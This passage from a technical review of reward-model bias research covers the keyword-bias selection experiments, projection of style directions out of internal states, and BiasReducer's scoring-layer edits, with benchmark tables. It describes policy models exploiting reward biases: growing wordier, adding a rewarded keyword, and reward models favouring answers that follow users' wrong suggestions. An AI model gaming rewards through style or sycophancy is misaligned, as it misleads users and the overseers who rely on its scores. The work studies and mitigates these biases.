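The researchers then had four public reward models choose among this policy model's answers. On pairs with similar content, all four preferred the version without the keyword. But as they chose from more candidates, the winning answer contained the keyword more often, because the answers with the keyword were better. Matched rewrites would not have revealed this problem. An accuracy test would not have revealed it either, because the reward models were picking the better answers.

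In another experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of answers from a policy model that mixed the two kinds of answer on all prompts. The share of chosen answers that contained the keyword rose from 45.4% with one candidate to 65.0% with two and 97.2% with 16. The two-candidate formula, applied to the keyword instead of correctness, implies that this reward model scored the answer with the keyword higher about 90% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it.

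Selection did not increase the keyword when answers with and without it were about equally good, so the link to quality was necessary. But even when the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, their share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% with 16 candidates.

The bias can also spread to a policy model that did not previously have the link. The researchers trained reward models on the same kind of skewed comparisons, then used those reward models to train two ordinary policy models. The share of answers containing the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

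Three methods for making reward models more robust did not solve the problem. With two of them, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers during training, but the policy model's win rate against its starting version reached only 64% and 70%. With the third, the win rate passed 90%, but by then nearly every answer contained the keyword.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the keyword to quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. But their results show that selection can still change a feature after a reward model's own biases are removed.

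### Why reversing the verdicts fails

Reversing all of a reward model's verdicts makes its correct ones wrong. The next table shows the effect on FsfairX's chat results on RM-Bench, first with every comparison reversed and then with only those between answers that differ in style.

| Comparisons | Original | All reversed | Reversed where styles differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (right answer more elaborate) | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
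| Normal (same style) | 72.1% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| Hard (wrong answer more elaborate) | 18.6% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| All nine pairings | 61.3% | 38.7% | 53.4% |

Limiting reversal to answers that differ in style protects the Normal comparisons, but the overall result is still worse than the original. To reverse only the Hard comparisons, a developer would already have to know which answer is wrong, which is what the reward model is meant to determine.

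On Hard comparisons, the average gap between the right and wrong answers' scores is q − s, where q is the effect of quality and s is the effect of style. Reversing the scores changes the gap to s − q, which penalizes quality as well as style. With 16 candidates, this would mean choosing the answer with the lowest original score, which may well be incoherent or cut off. A repair therefore has to remove the effect of style without changing the effect of quality.

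### Projecting out a direction

*One Bias After Another* tests a repair that needs no retraining. It works on the reward model's internal state at the end of an answer, which is a list of numbers. If a feature such as hedging always shifts this state in roughly the same direction, removing that direction should remove the feature's effect. The method has four steps:

1. Write pairs of answers that differ in the feature, such as a direct answer and a hedged one.
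2. Run the reward model on all of them and record the internal state h just before the scoring layer.
3. Average the states with the feature and those without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives the direction p.
4. For each new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p, so that h becomes h − (p·h)p, and then compute the score as usual.

In an invented example, the state has two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and the scoring layer multiplies them by 0.5 and 1 and adds the results. A short right answer with state (1, 2) scores 2.5, and a long wrong one with state (4, 1) scores 3. Removing the length direction p leaves (0, 2) and (0, 1), so the right answer now scores higher, 2 to 1. Real features overlap, and if p also carries some information about correctness, the projection removes that too.

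For length, the gap in accuracy between concise and verbose correct mathematics solutions shrank in all five reward models. In the AllenAI model, which penalizes verbosity most, it fell from 25.0 to 6.4 percentage points because accuracy on verbose solutions rose by 19.3 points. In Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.5 points. DeBERTa's gap almost closed because its accuracy on verbose solutions dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, which left it with no useful signal.

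The method reduces below-chance scoring most for hedged answers. Before it was applied, a hedged right answer lost to a direct wrong one more often than not in 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. Afterwards, this happened in only three, where the hedged right answer won 46% to 49% of the time. When the reward models could identify the right answer, they still scored its direct version above the hedged one in 55.5% to 76.5% of cases.

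The third bias is sensitivity to the order of the options within a question, which can affect even a scalar reward model. On multiple-choice mathematics, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with the position of the correct option by a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which the projection reduced to 4.3. The projection did not help Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose standard deviation was 7.6 points before and 7.7 after.

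The method failed to correct the model's tendency to agree with the user. Averaged over the four question sets, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions 52% of the time before the projection and 50% after it. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it accepted right suggestions 82% of the time before and only 28% after. The projection evidently removed useful information about when a user is right.

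The researchers also consider the writing style of particular language models resistant to this repair. They argue that this style is tied to content and depends on the prompt, so no single direction can capture it.

Removing the length or hedging direction had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The five models' average score on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% without the length direction and stayed at 70.1% without the hedging direction. A statistical test ruled out losses of 5 points or more. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the leaderboard's top five models.

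The length repair also carried over to best-of-64 selection. On grade-school mathematics problems, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new length direction from prompts of that kind, so a direction found on one kind of task may not suit another. They did not train a policy model with the repaired scores.

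### Editing the scoring layer for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues designed BiasReducer for developers who don't know in advance which feature will cause problems. It changes only the weights w of the scoring layer and covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

**Learning the features.** The researchers calculated the difference between the two answers' internal states in each of about 54,000 preference pairs. They trained a small network to compress these differences and rebuild them, reserving one number in the compressed version for each feature. They used measurements such as word counts to train each number to track its feature. For every feature except hedging, they also used rewritten answers to train the network on which direction means more of the feature. An extra number captured side effects of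 the rewriting.

**Preparing an edit for each feature.** The next step finds the direction C in which the internal state varies along with the feature, and reduces the weights' dependence on it:

w(λ) = w − λ ((w·C) / (C·C)) C

With λ = 1, the new weights have no component along C. With λ = 0.5, half of the original component remains, and with λ = 1.5, the component is half its original size and points in the opposite direction. Liu, Miao and colleagues tried values from 0.125 to 2. For each feature, they kept the value that changed scores most while lowering accuracy on about 13,000 held-out preference pairs by at most 2 percentage points.

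BiasReducer then chooses edits for a new dataset using only the answers and their scores, without labels for which answers are better. It ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with each, ranks them again by how much the edit for each would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. One version applies only the top edit, and the other combines up to four within the same 2-point limit. On JudgeBiasBench, 100 pairs gave the same top edit as the full data 89% of the time.

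The combined version raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Further training on augmented preference data, the stronger of two comparison methods, raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same benchmarks.

All five reward models now score above 50% on the Hard comparisons as a whole, but much of that is due to the safety items, which the next table excludes.

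| Reward model after editing | Hard chat | Hard code | Hard mathematics | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 44.4% | 62.3% | 56.2% | 39.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 55.9% | 36.1% | 28.6% | 43.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 34.0% | 28.3% | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 39.9% | 38.0% | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 49.5% | 53.8% | 46.8% | 45.2% |

After the edits, 10 of the 15 RM-Bench scores in the table are still below 50%, down from 13, although one of them, GRM-Llama3.1-8B's 49.5%, is indistinguishable from chance. The edits weaken the preference for style but can't make a reward model recognize correct code.

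Some of the gains come from overshooting. On Arena-StyleConflict, a single edit with λ = 1 raised the Skywork model's accuracy by 4.0 points, while the strength BiasReducer selected raised it by 16.4. For InternLM2's model, the gains were 4.3 and 16.3 points. The combined edit for the Skywork model used λ = 1.5 for length, which turns a preference for long answers into a penalty, and such a penalty raises accuracy on this test. Liu, Miao and colleagues report no results for RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, where a penalty on elaborate answers would lower accuracy.

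The 2-point limit only partly guards against this, because it applies to the held-out preference pairs and not to the new dataset. Without labels, BiasReducer can't determine whether long answers in the new data score well because of a bias or because they are better. The limit can also rule out an effective edit. At strength λ = 1, a single edit would have raised GRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on Hard comparisons by 22.8 points, but at the strength chosen within the limit, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points.

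### Do the gains reach the policy model?

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small policy models with RM-Mistral-7B's scores, once with the original scoring layer and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy model | Reward model used in training | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
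| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made Qwen3-4B much wordier and hardly any better. With the edited reward model, the share of needlessly wordy answers was lower in both policy models, by 15 and 16 percentage points, each a little more than two standard errors. Quality improved for Qwen3-4B and stayed the same for Llama-3.2-3B. The differences in sycophancy come from a handful of answers, and each condition appears to have been trained only once.

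Selection without training gave a similar result. When RM-Mistral-7B chose among 256 answers from Qwen3-4B, editing the reward model shortened the winning answers from 265 to 228 words on average, while judged quality was 4.96 before and 4.97 after. Quality did not fall with more candidates even when the model was unedited; it was 4.84 with 16 candidates and 4.96 with 256. The same model ranked the right answer first in only 16.5% of RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons, but on ordinary candidates its bias mostly made the chosen answers longer.

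These downstream tests used only RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that editing had improved most on Arena-StyleConflict, by 35.8 points. After editing, three of the other four still score the longer answer higher in most of that test's pairs, and no one has yet trained a policy model with their edited scores.
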